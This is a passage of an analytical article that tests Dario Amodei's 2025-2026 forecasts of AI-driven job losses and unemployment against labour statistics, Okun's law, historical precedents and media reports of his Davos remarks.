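Amodei may not have meant entry-level losses to account for the whole rise. The same Axios article says he warned of job losses across the white-collar professions, "especially entry-level gigs", and the reporters added that "tens of millions of jobs" could disappear. An extra 26.9 million unemployed people would fit that description.

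For unemployment to reach 20%, workers above entry level would also have to lose their jobs in large numbers. There are about 88 million white-collar jobs at all ages on the definition used above, and roughly 62 million of them are not entry-level in the high case. If 13 million entry-level jobs disappeared and nobody found other work, reaching 20% would take another 13.9 million losses, more than a fifth of those 62 million jobs.

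The evidence for losses on that scale is mixed. Anthropic's study found that workers in the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be older and better paid than other workers, so the technology is not confined to junior tasks. But *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) used résumés and job advertisements from more than 280,000 US firms to compare those that had hired people to build AI into their work with those that had not. Six quarters after the start of 2023, junior employment at the firms that had made such hires had fallen by about 9% relative to the other firms, while senior employment showed no such break. That fits a forecast of entry-level job losses well, but does not support a forecast that senior jobs will disappear too. The data end in 2025, however, and models have improved a great deal since.

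In its study, Anthropic calculates that if the tenth of workers most exposed to AI all lost their jobs, unemployment would rise from 4% to 13%. That would mean about 16 million people of all ages, not just junior staff, losing their jobs and none of them finding other work.

The consultancy BCG assessed about 165 million US jobs role by role and estimated that 10 to 15% of them could disappear within four to five years, according to CXM's *BCG Predicts Most Jobs Will Be Reshaped, Not Replaced, by AI*. That would be 16.5 to 24.8 million jobs, enough to raise unemployment to between 13.9 and 18.8% if none of those who lost their jobs found other work. If 19.3% of them stayed unemployed, as in the recent survey, the rate would be only 6 to 7%. Unemployment would reach 10% if about 59% of them stayed unemployed at the lower end of BCG's estimate, or about 40% at the upper end.

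Lower spending could eliminate more jobs. If a laid-off consultant stops eating out, the restaurant may let a waiter go. This effect alone would take the high case to 20% only if each lost office job led to the loss of slightly more than one job elsewhere. ITIF expects spending to create jobs, because unemployed graduates will still spend money from their parents, their savings or the government, and shops will hire people to serve them. But a parent who pays a son's rent has less to spend on other things, and the son almost certainly spends less than he would have on a salary. Savings and government borrowing would reduce the fall in demand but wouldn't produce the increase ITIF describes. Amodei's scenario also includes a booming economy, so other people would have to increase their spending by more than the unemployed cut theirs.

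It is easy to double-count graduates who are never hired. If a firm promotes a junior analyst and abolishes the old post, the graduate who would have filled it is unemployed, provided she keeps looking for work. The formula already includes her, because that post is one of the lost half. Graduates would add to the total only if more people entered the labour force than left it, since the economy would then need extra jobs to keep the unemployment rate steady.

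Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) expects the opposite, that retirements will shrink the labour force until 2033. This would make Amodei's figures harder to reach. If the labour force shrank by 2 million, for example, 11.6 million jobs instead of 9.8 million would have to disappear for unemployment to reach 10%.

### What this means for the figure of 10%

Entry-level job losses alone could raise unemployment to only about 10%, and only if entry-level work is defined very broadly and either the jobs disappear very quickly or very few of the people who lose them find new work. For unemployment to reach 20%, many more jobs would have to disappear, either among senior staff or outside offices.

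Amodei's forecast about junior jobs could therefore support, by itself, only the 10% end of his earlier range, which is the figure he gave at Davos. He could have stopped mentioning 20% without changing his mind about those jobs, though there is no sign that he chose 10% by a calculation like this one. The forecast about junior jobs could also come true with unemployment below 10%. In the middle case, where people find new work as often as they have recently, half of all entry-level office jobs would disappear and the unemployment rate would be 5.2%.

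## The Davos figure: 10% unemployment alongside 5 to 10% growth

Amodei gave the 10% figure on 20 January 2026, in a Wall Street Journal interview at Davos. According to the transcript in Chiang's *Read With Me*, the interviewer opened by asking whether businesses, policymakers and governments were doing enough to prepare for AI. Amodei said no. He described how steadily the models were improving while public opinion swung back and forth, and then, without having been asked about unemployment, offered the economy as one example of the risks.

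### The Wall Street Journal interview

Amodei said that AI would bring very high economic growth "and potentially also very high unemployment and inequality". In the past, fast growth had always meant plenty of jobs, but no earlier technology had been so disruptive. He then put numbers on the combination. Growth of 5 or 10% together with 10% unemployment was "not logically inconsistent at all", he said, and had simply never happened before. (Growth here means the yearly rise in gross domestic product, or GDP, the value of everything the economy produces, after allowing for inflation.)

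He gave no date or probability for this, so he was saying only that 10% unemployment is possible. He was more definite about growth. He applied the word "potentially" only to unemployment and inequality, and later in the interview he said "I predict we're going to get" fast growth in the developed world.

His other remarks were also less cautious than the sentence with the numbers. When the interviewer asked how society might adapt, he said that government would need some role in a displacement "that's this macroeconomically large", as if the displacement were certain. He thought people could adjust, but saw no awareness of what was coming. A listener could reasonably conclude that he expects mass unemployment, and perhaps he does, but he didn't say how likely 10% unemployment was or when it might arrive.

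His main example was computer programming. Some of Anthropic's engineering leads had told him they no longer wrote code and only edited what Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's newest model, wrote. Anthropic had built Claude Cowork, a version of its coding tool for other office work, in about a week and a half, almost entirely with that model. Amodei said that engineers still have a job if they do only 10% of the work, but that this will not last forever. Software might become so cheap that an app made for a single meeting would cost a few cents.

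The example supports his claim about growth much better than his claim about unemployment, since the engineers he described still worked at Anthropic. If each engineer can produce ten times as much software, the company needs as many engineers as before when demand also grows tenfold, and half as many when it grows only fivefold. The effect on jobs therefore depends on demand as much as on what the model can do, and Amodei did not estimate how much more software people would want at a few cents an app.

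An audience member asked what AI companies owed to the people and countries left behind, and Amodei replied by describing his worst case. In it, the economy of a "zeroth world" of about 10 million people, some 7 million of them in Silicon Valley and the rest elsewhere, breaks away from everyone else's. National growth of 10% might then mean growth of 50% within that group. He called this a nightmare and almost dystopian.

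It is also the easiest way to see how his two numbers could both be true. Suppose those 10 million people start out producing 10% of the country's output (an assumption for illustration, not Amodei's figure) and increase it by 50% a year, while everyone else's output stays flat. The whole economy grows by 5% in the first year, 7.1% in the second and 10% in the third. That covers Amodei's range of growth, and unemployment outside the group could be rising the whole time.

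Amodei wanted government to spread the gains. He said Anthropic's index of how people use Claude was a first step, because any policy would be "blind" until somebody could measure the change. People would then need help adapting within their jobs or moving to new ones, and he expected more jobs in the physical world and fewer in knowledge work. He was sure there would be enough money, since growth might balance the budget by itself. So he thought it was time to worry less about discouraging growth and more about who shares in it, which he admitted was the opposite of the prevailing view.

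### The Bloomberg interview

Amodei made the same point about fast growth and high unemployment that day in a conversation with John Micklethwait, the editor-in-chief of Bloomberg. Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026) summarizes the conversation and quotes him. He said people might expect fast growth to bring inflation, but not unemployment. AI differs, he argued, because it "moves up the cognitive waterline", displacing a class of workers across many industries rather than the workers of one industry.

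He described the harm more loosely to Micklethwait than to the Journal, as unemployment "or at least underemployment", and mentioned low-wage jobs. The difference matters for checking the claim, because the official unemployment rate doesn't count underemployed people as unemployed. They have jobs, but with too few hours or below their skill level. Even the broader U-6 measure would miss a law graduate working full time in a shop who would rather be a lawyer.

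The Bloomberg version could therefore come true with the official rate still at 4.4%. It may also be more realistic, because most people who lose a job find another, often on lower pay. But someone who expects underemployment should not expect the unemployment rate to reach 10%. Amodei did not say which of the two he thought more likely. In that interview, he gave a time frame for the loss of half of entry-level office jobs, but not for the combination of growth and unemployment.

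Amodei was more certain about what governments would do. He said everyone would come to see the need for "some kind of macroeconomic intervention" and that the issue would not be partisan. He also thought the gap between rich and poor, measured against GDP, was already wider than in the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth-century period of great industrial fortunes, mostly for reasons other than AI.

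### How the remark became a prediction

Some outlets kept Amodei's qualifications. PYMNTS used "could" in its headline and presented the numbers as a possibility in the article. The Journal's report, as Slashdot reproduced it, opened with Amodei predicting a future in which AI "will" bring growth but "could" lead to widespread unemployment, the same distinction he had made.

Others dropped the distinction. Stellar Moments wrote that Amodei "forecasts" fast growth paired with high unemployment and called this his most striking prediction. Axios' *Trump, AI at Davos* (2026) reported that he had "bluntly warned of vast job loss". Shontell (2026), in *CEOs at Davos were split on how bad the AI job wipeout*, reported him as saying that software engineers were six to 12 months from being obsolete, whereas he told the Journal that they still had things to do. In 2025, The Decoder's headline *Anthropic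 CEO predicts 20% unemployment from AI* had likewise presented the top of his range as a prediction.

Shontell reports a rebuttal to Amodei's prediction from David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, who thought the worry about jobs was far overblown given the job numbers at the time. That is a fair answer to someone who says mass unemployment has begun, but it doesn't address whether unemployment could rise alongside fast growth later.

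Many people who followed Davos probably missed the remark. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) led with Amodei's view that selling advanced chips to China was a national security blunder. eWeek's headline featured his comparison of such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Its article quoted the growth and unemployment figures further down, and suggested that the chip line undersold what he had said.

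At least one summary gives a higher unemployment figure. AICV's *Anthropic CEO Warns of 10–20% Unemployment Alongside GDP Growth at Davos* (2026), from a group that runs AI training in California's Coachella Valley, says Amodei projected unemployment of 10 to 20% with growth of 5 to 10%. He almost certainly did not say this to the Journal, since the transcript of that interview gives only 10%. The excerpts CNBC (2026) published from its interview with him the next day contain no unemployment figure, and neither does the account of his Bloomberg interview in Stellar Moments.

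AICV probably merged the Davos remarks with those of May 2025. It does not name the interview it summarises, and some of its other material looks older. For example, it presents his proposal for a federal transparency rule as an alternative to a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected in mid-2025. In a July review of his record, Fortune (2026) traced the range of 10 to 20% to the Axios interview. However, Amodei spoke several times at Davos, including on a panel with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that the World Economic Forum released as a podcast, so he may have repeated the old range there. The safest figure to attribute to him at Davos is 10%.

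### The two pairs of numbers

The Davos remark is closest to the scenario Amodei described to Axios in May 2025, which combined 10% growth and a balanced budget with 20% of people out of work. The balanced budget came up again at Davos eight months later, but the unemployment figure had halved to 10% and the growth figure had gone from 10% to "five or 10%".

This may not mean much, since both pairs only illustrate a possible future and 10% is also within the range of the warning he gave with a timeframe. But if he still thought 20% was a serious danger, one might have expected him to mention it.

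Amodei's growth figure had already begun to change in December, when he said at the DealBook Summit that AI could raise annual productivity growth to as much as 5 or 10%, according to eWeek. Productivity is output per worker or per hour worked, so this is not the same as the economy growing by 5 or 10%. If output per worker rises by 5% a year while unemployment climbs from 4.4 to 10% over three years, the economy grows by only about 2.9% a year because fewer people are working. If output per worker rises by 10% a year, the economy grows by about 7.8%.

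### What Okun's law predicts

Amodei was right that the combination is logically consistent, but that is a low bar. The stronger reason for doubt is a pattern in past data. In the early 1960s the American economist Arthur Okun observed that unemployment falls when the economy grows faster than its trend and rises when it grows more slowly. Estimates of the size of the effect vary, but a common version for the United States is

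change in the unemployment rate = −0.5 × (growth − trend growth).

Trend growth is the rate of economic growth at which unemployment stays constant. It depends on how fast the labour force and productivity grow, and has been roughly 2% in the United States in recent years.

At 5% growth, the economy is 3 points above trend, so unemployment should fall by 1.5 points a year. At 10% growth, it should fall by 4 points a year. Starting from the 4.4% of December 2025, the rate after one year would be 2.9% with 5% growth and 0.4% with 10% growth. The lowest monthly US rate since 1948 is 2.5%, in 1953. After three years, the rate would be below zero in both cases. Economists fitted the rule to ordinary booms and slumps, so it can't be expected to hold exactly through three years of 10% growth. But for most of the past, unemployment has moved in the direction the rule predicts, and in Amodei's scenario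 it would rise instead of falling.

The weak point is the assumption about trend growth. If AI made each worker far more productive, trend growth would rise, and 5% growth might be slow for an economy capable of 9%. Under Okun's law, unemployment would then rise. To go from 4.4% to 10% in three years, unemployment would have to rise by almost 1.9 points a year, which requires growth about 3.7 points below trend. Trend growth would have to be about 8.7% if the economy grew by 5%, and about 13.7% if it grew by 10%.

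Amodei's scenario is consistent with Okun's law only if AI at least quadruples the US economy's trend growth rate in a very short time.

### How fast output per worker would have to grow

A simpler calculation needs no rule of thumb at all. Output is the number of workers multiplied by the output of each, so

growth in output per worker = (1 + growth in output) ÷ (1 + growth in employment) − 1.

If unemployment rises from 4.4% to 10%, the employed share of the labour force falls from 95.6% to 90%. If the labour force stays the same size, there are 5.9% fewer workers, or about 2% fewer each year for three years. For the economy to grow by 5% a year with 2% fewer workers, each remaining worker has to produce 7.1% more than the year before (1.05 ÷ 0.98 = 1.071).

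The table shows how fast output per worker would have to grow each year for three pairs of numbers, depending on how long unemployment takes to rise from 4.4%.

| Time taken | 5% growth, 10% unemployment (Davos) | 10% growth, 10% unemployment (Davos) | 10% growth, 20% unemployment (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 11.5% | 16.8% | 31.5% |
| Three years | 7.1% | 12.2% | 16.7% |
| Five years | 6.3% | 11.3% | 14.0% |

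These figures are lower than the trend rates that Okun's law implies because the law reflects normal slumps. When employers run short of customers, they cut hours and keep some underused staff, and some job seekers stop looking, so output falls by more than the rise in unemployment alone would suggest. An employer who replaces staff with software has no reason to keep idle workers, so the simpler calculation is probably the better guide to the kind of unemployment Amodei describes.

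US output per hour has grown by about 2% a year on average since the late 1940s. It grew by nearly 3% a year in its best long stretches, the quarter-century after the Second World War and the decade from the mid-1990s. Even the mildest Davos case requires more than twice that rate, and the case with 10% growth requires about four times that rate, or roughly 12% a year for three years. The May 2025 pair of figures requires even faster growth, so the Davos figures are clearly more plausible by this measure, but 12% a year for three years is still an extraordinary claim about any large economy. Poorer countries have come closer to such rates by adopting technology that richer ones already had.

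Sacks told CNBC at Davos that the US economy had grown by 5.4% in the last quarter of 2025, though the government had not yet published a figure. Quarterly growth is usually quoted at an annual rate, so one quarter at 5.4% adds only about 1.3% to output. One such quarter is weak evidence for Amodei's scenario, which would require a dozen in a row, with fewer people working in each.

Amodei told Micklethwait that the models could already do perhaps ten times what companies were able to put to use, because tens of thousands of employees have to learn new ways of working, which can take years. Productivity rises only when companies use the models, so if adoption is as slow as he described, 7% a year is hard to reach soon. But once companies did catch up, the unused ability would allow several years of very fast growth.

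Another difficulty is that AI would not speed up the whole economy evenly. Amodei expects robotics to advance more slowly than knowledge work. Suppose AI can accelerate the activities that produce half of output, while the other half (building houses, caring for the old, growing food) keeps growing at 2%. For the whole economy to grow by 5%, the first half has to grow by 8%, and for 10% it has to grow by 18%. If software also becomes "essentially free", as he suggested, people will spend a shrinking share of their money on it. Statisticians weight each product by what people spend on it, so a hundredfold increase in nearly free software could add little to measured growth.

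### Fast growth with high unemployment in the past

Amodei told the Journal that the combination was one "we've almost ever seen before", evidently meaning almost never, and a few sentences later said that it had never happened. The combination is rare, as he first said, but it has happened if all that matters is whether both numbers were high in the same year.

The United States combined high unemployment with fast growth during the recovery from the Depression. Real GDP grew by about 11% in 1934, 9% in 1935 and 13% in 1936. On Lebergott's figures, unemployment was still about 22% in 1934 and 17% in 1936. The economist Michael Darby later counted people on government work-relief schemes as employed, which Lebergott had not done, and got about 10% for 1936. Darby's figure matches the unemployment rate Amodei named at Davos, and growth that year was above the top of Amodei's range.

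Ireland did something similar in the mid-1990s. Its economy grew by nearly 10% in 1995 with unemployment at around 12%. (Irish GDP exaggerates how well the Irish were doing, because it includes the profits of foreign companies that produce there, but growth was very fast by any measure.)

In both countries, unemployment was high because of earlier troubles and fell as the economy grew. US unemployment dropped by about 8 percentage points between 1933 and 1936 on Lebergott's figures, and Irish unemployment was down to around 4% by 2000. In Amodei's scenario, unemployment starts at 4.4% and the same technology raises both output and unemployment. Neither country is a precedent for that, and he could fairly say that both followed the old pattern he thinks AI will break.

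Cases of unemployment rising during an expansion are rarer. After the US recession of 2001 ended that November, unemployment kept rising, from 5.5% to 6.3% in June 2003, while productivity grew unusually fast. Companies produced more without hiring, which resembles the mechanism Amodei has in mind. But the economy grew by less than 3% a year, and unemployment rose by less than one percentage point.

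China around the year 2000 comes much closer. State-owned companies laid off tens of millions of workers from overstaffed factories while the economy grew by roughly 8% a year or more. The official unemployment rate hardly moved, but it counted only people who registered as unemployed. Using household surveys, the economists Shuaizhang Feng, Yingyao Hu and Robert Moffitt estimated that urban unemployment rose from about 4% in the early 1990s to about 10% in the 2000s, the level Amodei named. Growth was slower around 2000 than in the early 1990s, but it was still fast, and the layoffs helped make the companies more productive.

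China is not a good model for the United States in most respects. It was a poor country catching up with richer ones, a government decision rather than a new technology set off the layoffs, and rural migrants took many of the new urban jobs that the laid-off workers might otherwise have had. But its experience shows that fast growth need not bring unemployment down, even over several years, if expanding companies don't want to hire the people who lose their jobs. A 50-year-old steelworker in Shenyang could not easily become an electronics assembler in Shenzhen. Amodei would have to show that a junior analyst in New York will be in a similar position.

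### Who would buy the output

An old objection to this scenario is that unemployed people buy less, so companies sell less and growth stops. One reader of the Slashdot summary traced the idea to Marx, who imagined steam-powered machines leaving so many people without wages that the machines' owners had hardly anyone to sell to.

The size of the problem depends on how many people are out of work and on who receives the new income. Wages and benefits make up roughly three-fifths of US GDP. If 5.9% fewer people have jobs, and those who lost them had earned average pay, the lost pay comes to about 3.5% of the original GDP. Over the same three years, growth of 5% a year would add 15.8% to GDP. If the newly unemployed spent nothing, other buyers would have to increase their purchases by about 19% of the original GDP.

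If pay rises as fast as output per worker, the people who still have jobs earn 23% more by the third year and can buy most of what the economy produces. The objection is then weak at 10% unemployment. But Amodei also expects high inequality. If average pay does not rise, the share of GDP that goes to workers falls from 60% to about 49% in three years, and nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of companies. Rich people spend a smaller part of their income than others do, so to keep demand up they would have to invest the rest, for example in data centres and power stations. Such investment can keep demand up for years, but it gets harder to justify if the customers for what the data centres produce are getting poorer.

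Government could also make up the difference, as Amodei proposed. Replacing the lost wages in full would cost 3.5% of the original GDP, less than a quarter of what three years of 5% growth would add. On his own assumptions, then, he is right that the money will be there. But Congress might not vote to redistribute it, and Amodei himself said that most people in politics at the time wanted the opposite.

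Others have since paired similar growth with much higher unemployment. Anthropic's own scenarios of September 2026 put growth as high as 15%, according to Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026). That November, the economist Nouriel Roubini projected US growth accelerating from 2 to 10% and unemployment reaching 80% by 2050, according to BigGo Finance's *'Dr. Doom' Roubini Turns Bearish on AI* (2026). He also wants a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), universal healthcare and a universal inheritance. The demand objection becomes very serious at 80% unemployment, because most households would have no wages and companies would depend on customers spending money given to them by the government or someone else.

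At 10% unemployment, it is more a warning about the order of events. If employers cut staff before profits, investment or government payments have made up for the lost wages, spending falls and the economy goes into an ordinary recession. Unemployment could still reach 10% that way, as it did in 1982 and 2009, but without the growth that Amodei expects will pay for the remedy.

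## Whether Amodei kept the one-to-five-year horizon at Davos

On 20 January 2026, Amodei gave the Wall Street Journal an unemployment figure but did not say when it would be reached. He did give a date that same day, without an unemployment figure, on the panel "The Day After AGI" with Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do everything a human mind can, though definitions vary.) The moderator asked whether he still stood by his forecast about entry-level office jobs, and he said he did.

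### The question and the answer

Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, brought up Amodei's forecast that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within one to five years. She discussed it first with Hassabis, then asked Amodei whether it would take longer than he had thought. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he replied, "I have about the same view", and a little later said, "One to five years as of six months ago, I would stick with that."

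Amodei renewed his forecast about junior jobs in this exchange, but neither speaker mentioned the 10 to 20% unemployment range that Axios had reported in the same sentence as that forecast. His answer doesn't show whether he still expected 20% unemployment.

### When the five years end

| Counted from | Earliest date | Latest date | His words at Davos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios interview, May 2025 | May 2026 | May 2030 | "as of six months ago, I would stick with that" |
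| Davos, January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2031 | "again, somewhere between a year and five years" |

Six months before Davos was July 2025, but Amodei almost certainly meant the Axios interview, which was nearly eight months before Davos. That phrase ties the forecast to its original date. He used the other phrase a few sentences later, about how long it would take for AI progress to "overwhelm our ability to adapt", and in ordinary speech that would mean counting from the day he spoke. But that is a different event from the loss of half of entry-level jobs, and workers could run out of other jobs to move to before that loss or long after it. May 2030 is the better deadline because the first phrase is about the forecast itself.

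The early end of the range is harder to reconcile with the original date. Counted from May 2025, "one to five years" had become about four months to four years and four months by the time of Davos. On ITIF's broad count, half of entry-level office jobs is 13 million. Employers would have had to cut about 3 million jobs a month to eliminate that many by May 2026, or about 3 million a year to do so by May 2030. Nobody on the panel described anything like the faster rate. If Amodei was keeping to his original dates, the early end of his range was already close to impossible, and he would have done better to say "two to four years". This is the best reason to think he had restarted the count, perhaps without noticing.

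*The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), the essay Amodei published six days later, does not settle the matter. In it, he writes that he "predicted" in 2025 that AI could displace half of these jobs in the next one to five years, which fits a period starting in 2025. A footnote gives his current view, that AI "will disrupt" half of them over one to five years, but gives no starting date. "Will" is stronger than "could", but "disrupt" is weaker than "displace", because a junior analyst whose work changes completely still has a job. Axios quoted the footnote under the label "Massive job loss".

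Whether the forecast proves right can depend on whether its one-to-five-year horizon starts in May 2025 or at Davos, eight months later. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*). By then the one-year version of the forecast had failed if counted from May 2025, but still had six months to run if counted from Davos. If the jobs go in the autumn of 2030, the five-year version will be right only if counted from Davos.

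### Why jobs would go more slowly than AI improves

Amodei pointed out an apparent contradiction in his own views. He thought AI might be better than humans at everything in one to two years, "maybe a little longer", yet he said it could take up to five years for only half of entry-level office jobs to disappear.

His case for the short timeline is that models good at programming and research speed up the development of the next models, which are better still at both. He thought that in six to 12 months a model might be doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish. Making chips and training models still take time, so he could imagine the process lasting a few years, but he found it very hard to see how it could last longer.

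Amodei gave two reasons why job losses would come later. The first, "this lag", is that employers are slow to adopt new technology. The second, "this replacement thing", is that workers who lose one kind of job move to another, as people did when machines took over farming and they moved to factories and later to offices.

Slow adoption preserves entry-level jobs. When workers move to other jobs, the entry-level jobs are still lost, but the unemployment rate stays down. Amodei worried that within one to five years, compounding progress would outpace people's ability to find other work. This was the closest he came on the panel to putting a date on mass unemployment, but he gave no unemployment rate.

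His own record offers good evidence for slow adoption. Early in 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. According to Fortune (2026), this was largely true at Anthropic, but in most other businesses the share was about 20 to 40%. He was right about what the technology could do but too optimistic about how fast other companies, where most entry-level office jobs are, would use it.

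In the essay, Amodei accepted that adoption would take years in some places, and said this was why his range extends to five years. But he wrote that slow adoption would "merely buy us time". He argued that businesses are taking up AI much faster than any earlier technology, and that start-ups will either help slow companies use it or take their customers. A new law firm with five lawyers and many AI agents could win work from a firm with a hundred junior associates, even if the older firm never adopted AI. That is plausible, but clients also take time to change lawyers, and Amodei did not estimate how long any of this would take. If AI that is better than everyone arrives in January 2028, two years after Davos, employers and start-ups will have two years and four months to eliminate half of these jobs before the original deadline.

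The shift away from farming was much slower. According to the essay, 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago and the share is now in the low single digits, an average fall of about a third of a percentage point a year. If 13 million of the 163 million jobs that existed in May 2025 disappeared over five years, the fall would be 1.6 points a year, between four and five times as fast. Much of the move off the land also happened between generations, as farmers' children took factory jobs, whereas a 24-year-old paralegal would have to change occupations herself.

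### Evidence of job losses by January 2026

Beddoes was not convinced that anything had started. US unemployment had risen, she said, but all the economic studies she had looked at attributed the rise to overhiring after the pandemic. If anything, companies were hiring people to build AI. She asked Hassabis whether new jobs would appear, as economists have usually argued in response to the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that the amount of work is fixed.

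Her objection was a good answer to the claim that AI was already causing mass unemployment, but it is weak evidence against a forecast whose earliest date was still months away. The over-hiring explanation will also get weaker with time. A company that hired too many people in 2022 might still be cutting back in 2025, but if junior hiring is still depressed in 2028, it will be difficult to blame over-hiring during the pandemic.

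Amodei agreed with her that there had been no effect on the labour market when he made his forecast, and denied having claimed otherwise. His quotes in the 2025 article support that denial. But the reporters followed his remark about the move to automation with "That scenario has begun" and then listed recent layoffs, so readers had some reason to think the warning was about the present.

Amodei thought there might now be "just a little beginnings of it" in software and coding, but in the essay he agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. The two statements are compatible only if those beginnings were too small to count as job displacement.

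His evidence came from Anthropic, where he could "look forward to a time" when the company would need fewer people at junior and then intermediate level. (Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) quotes him as saying "I didn't see it within Anthropic", but this is probably a transcription error. The Forum's transcript and the one in Gee (2026), in *Letters #314/315*, both have "I even see it", which fits the rest of his sentence.) Amodei was describing a reduction he expected, not one that had happened, so he was supporting one forecast with another. An actual cut in junior staff would have been striking evidence, because he had told the panel that Anthropic's revenue grew from $1 billion to $10 billion in 2025. He also included mid-level staff, whom the forecast about entry-level jobs leaves out.

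Hassabis had noticed something similar at his own company, perhaps slower hiring for junior jobs and internships. Two leading AI developers would probably see such an effect early, so they are a poor guide to how soon a bank or an insurance company will follow.

### Hassabis's view

Hassabis expected AI to follow the usual pattern of major new technologies over the next five years or so, disrupting some jobs and creating new, more valuable ones. He thought it would begin to affect entry-level jobs and internships in 2026, but that AI tools, which almost anyone can use for next to nothing, could more than compensate for this. He would tell undergraduates to become extremely proficient with these tools, which might prepare them better for a profession than a traditional internship would.

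This is sensible advice for one student, but it works less well for all of them, because graduates who are all good with the same tools have no advantage over each other and still need somebody to hire them. An internship gives a student a contact at an employer as well as practice.

Hassabis expected AGI later than Amodei did. He still gave it a 50% chance by the end of the decade, as he had the year before, but later in the session he spoke of "five to 10 years", which from Davos means January 2031 to January 2036. The two estimates are only just consistent, since a 50% chance by the end of 2030 puts his median at the very start of the longer range. He said AI was advancing fastest in programming and mathematics, partly because answers there are easy to check, whereas a prediction in chemistry or physics may need an experiment. He also thought that AI could not yet come up with the important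 questions and theories itself. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports a later talk at Davos in which Hassabis listed other gaps, including continuous learning, learning from a few examples and long-term memory.

Amodei suggested that he and Hassabis might agree about jobs and differ only on when AGI would arrive. He was partly right, since both expected the old pattern to break down at some point. On Amodei's timeline that could happen well before 2030, while on Hassabis's it would probably happen around the end of the forecast period or later.

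But half of entry-level jobs could disappear without AGI. Amodei had based his original warning on models about as good as a college student. He and Hassabis did disagree about the years before AGI. Hassabis expected new work to make up for the lost junior jobs, and Amodei feared that it would not. Neither estimated how many new jobs there would be. Amodei said of the timeline that "it's possible [Hassabis is] just right and I'm just wrong," and that he would prefer to have the five to ten years.

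### Reports that dropped "entry-level"

The Decoder's *Deepmind and Anthropic CEOs expect AI to hit entry-level jobs and internships* accurately reported that the renewed forecast covered half of office jobs for young professionals over one to five years. Kahn reported Amodei as saying that 50% of white-collar jobs "would disappear within five years", omitting "entry-level" and changing "could" to "would". The United States has about 88 million white-collar jobs on the broad definition used earlier. Half of them is 44 million, compared with 13 million in the highest estimate for entry-level jobs alone. If all 44 million people kept looking for work and none found it, unemployment would reach about 30%, higher than in 1933.

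The mistake may have started with Beddoes's follow-up question to Amodei, which in Gee's transcript is about "half of all white-collar jobs". The Forum's version of the question includes "entry-level", and in Digital Watch's transcript Amodei starts to answer before she has finished. All three transcripts include "entry-level" when she introduces the subject a few minutes earlier, so he was almost certainly agreeing to the narrower forecast.

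Ten months later, the headline of Ishtiaque (2026), *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs*, omitted the same word, although the article's summary included it. Neither the headline nor the summary gives a start date for the five years. A reader who counted from the article's publication date would arrive at November 2031, a year and a half after the original deadline.

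## The January 2026 essay: why AI might outrun workers' ability to adapt

At Davos, Amodei worried that AI would improve faster than people could find other work, but he had little time to explain why. He gave his reasons on 26 January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words. Most of the essay concerns other dangers, such as biological terrorism, dictatorship and AI systems that escape human control, and jobs take up part of one of its five chapters. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

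### The numbers in the essay

In the essay, Amodei repeats his forecast that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, but he gives no unemployment rate. He does use the range "10–20%", but for the annual economic growth he thinks AI might bring, which is twice the 5 to 10% he had mentioned at Davos six days earlier. Anyone who remembers the Axios interview could easily mistake this range for his old unemployment forecast.

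Several experts, including the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, commented on drafts, so Amodei probably left out the unemployment rate on purpose. He may still have believed in 10 or 20% but decided that he couldn't defend a particular figure.

One footnote implies a much larger upheaval than the loss of junior office jobs. To show that AI could bring in $3 trillion a year, Amodei values all human labour at $60 trillion a year and imagines a company that supplies a quarter of it at a fifth of the human price (60 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 3). If all of that replaced existing work, one company's models would be doing a quarter of the work people are now paid to do. Amodei draws no conclusion about unemployment from this, and adds that demand for labour would almost certainly grow as labour became cheaper.

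Amodei is inconsistent about how sure he is. In the introduction he writes that nothing in the essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", but he later says he "would bet pretty strongly against" the idea that workers will adapt to AI roughly as they adapted to earlier machines. That is a judgment about likelihood, though it doesn't predict an unemployment rate. He could be right in a country with 6% unemployment if wages there did badly for ten years.

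### How farm workers adapted

Amodei uses farming to illustrate how workers normally adapt. Better ploughs made farmers more productive, and their wages rose. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over whole parts of the job. A farmer whose machines did 90% of the work could do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, and so produce ten times as much. Amodei used this 90% example again in May, according to Fortune (2026). Finally, combine harvesters and tractors did nearly everything, farm employment collapsed, and people moved to factories and later to offices.

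The 90% example implies that employment could hold up until automation is nearly complete and then fall suddenly. If machines do 99% of a job, the last 1% can still keep everyone busy, provided customers want a hundred times as much of the product, but at 100% there is nothing left for workers to do. Seyed Hosseini, who co-wrote the study of junior hiring described earlier, and a co-author similarly argue in *Five misunderstandings about AI’s labor impacts* (2026) that even 1% of today's kinds of job could be enough to employ most people if AI made the economy large enough.

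When each worker can produce more, customers often do not want that much more. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout machines and one attendant. The attendant is very productive, but customers do not buy four times as many groceries, so three jobs disappear.

### Why AI may be different

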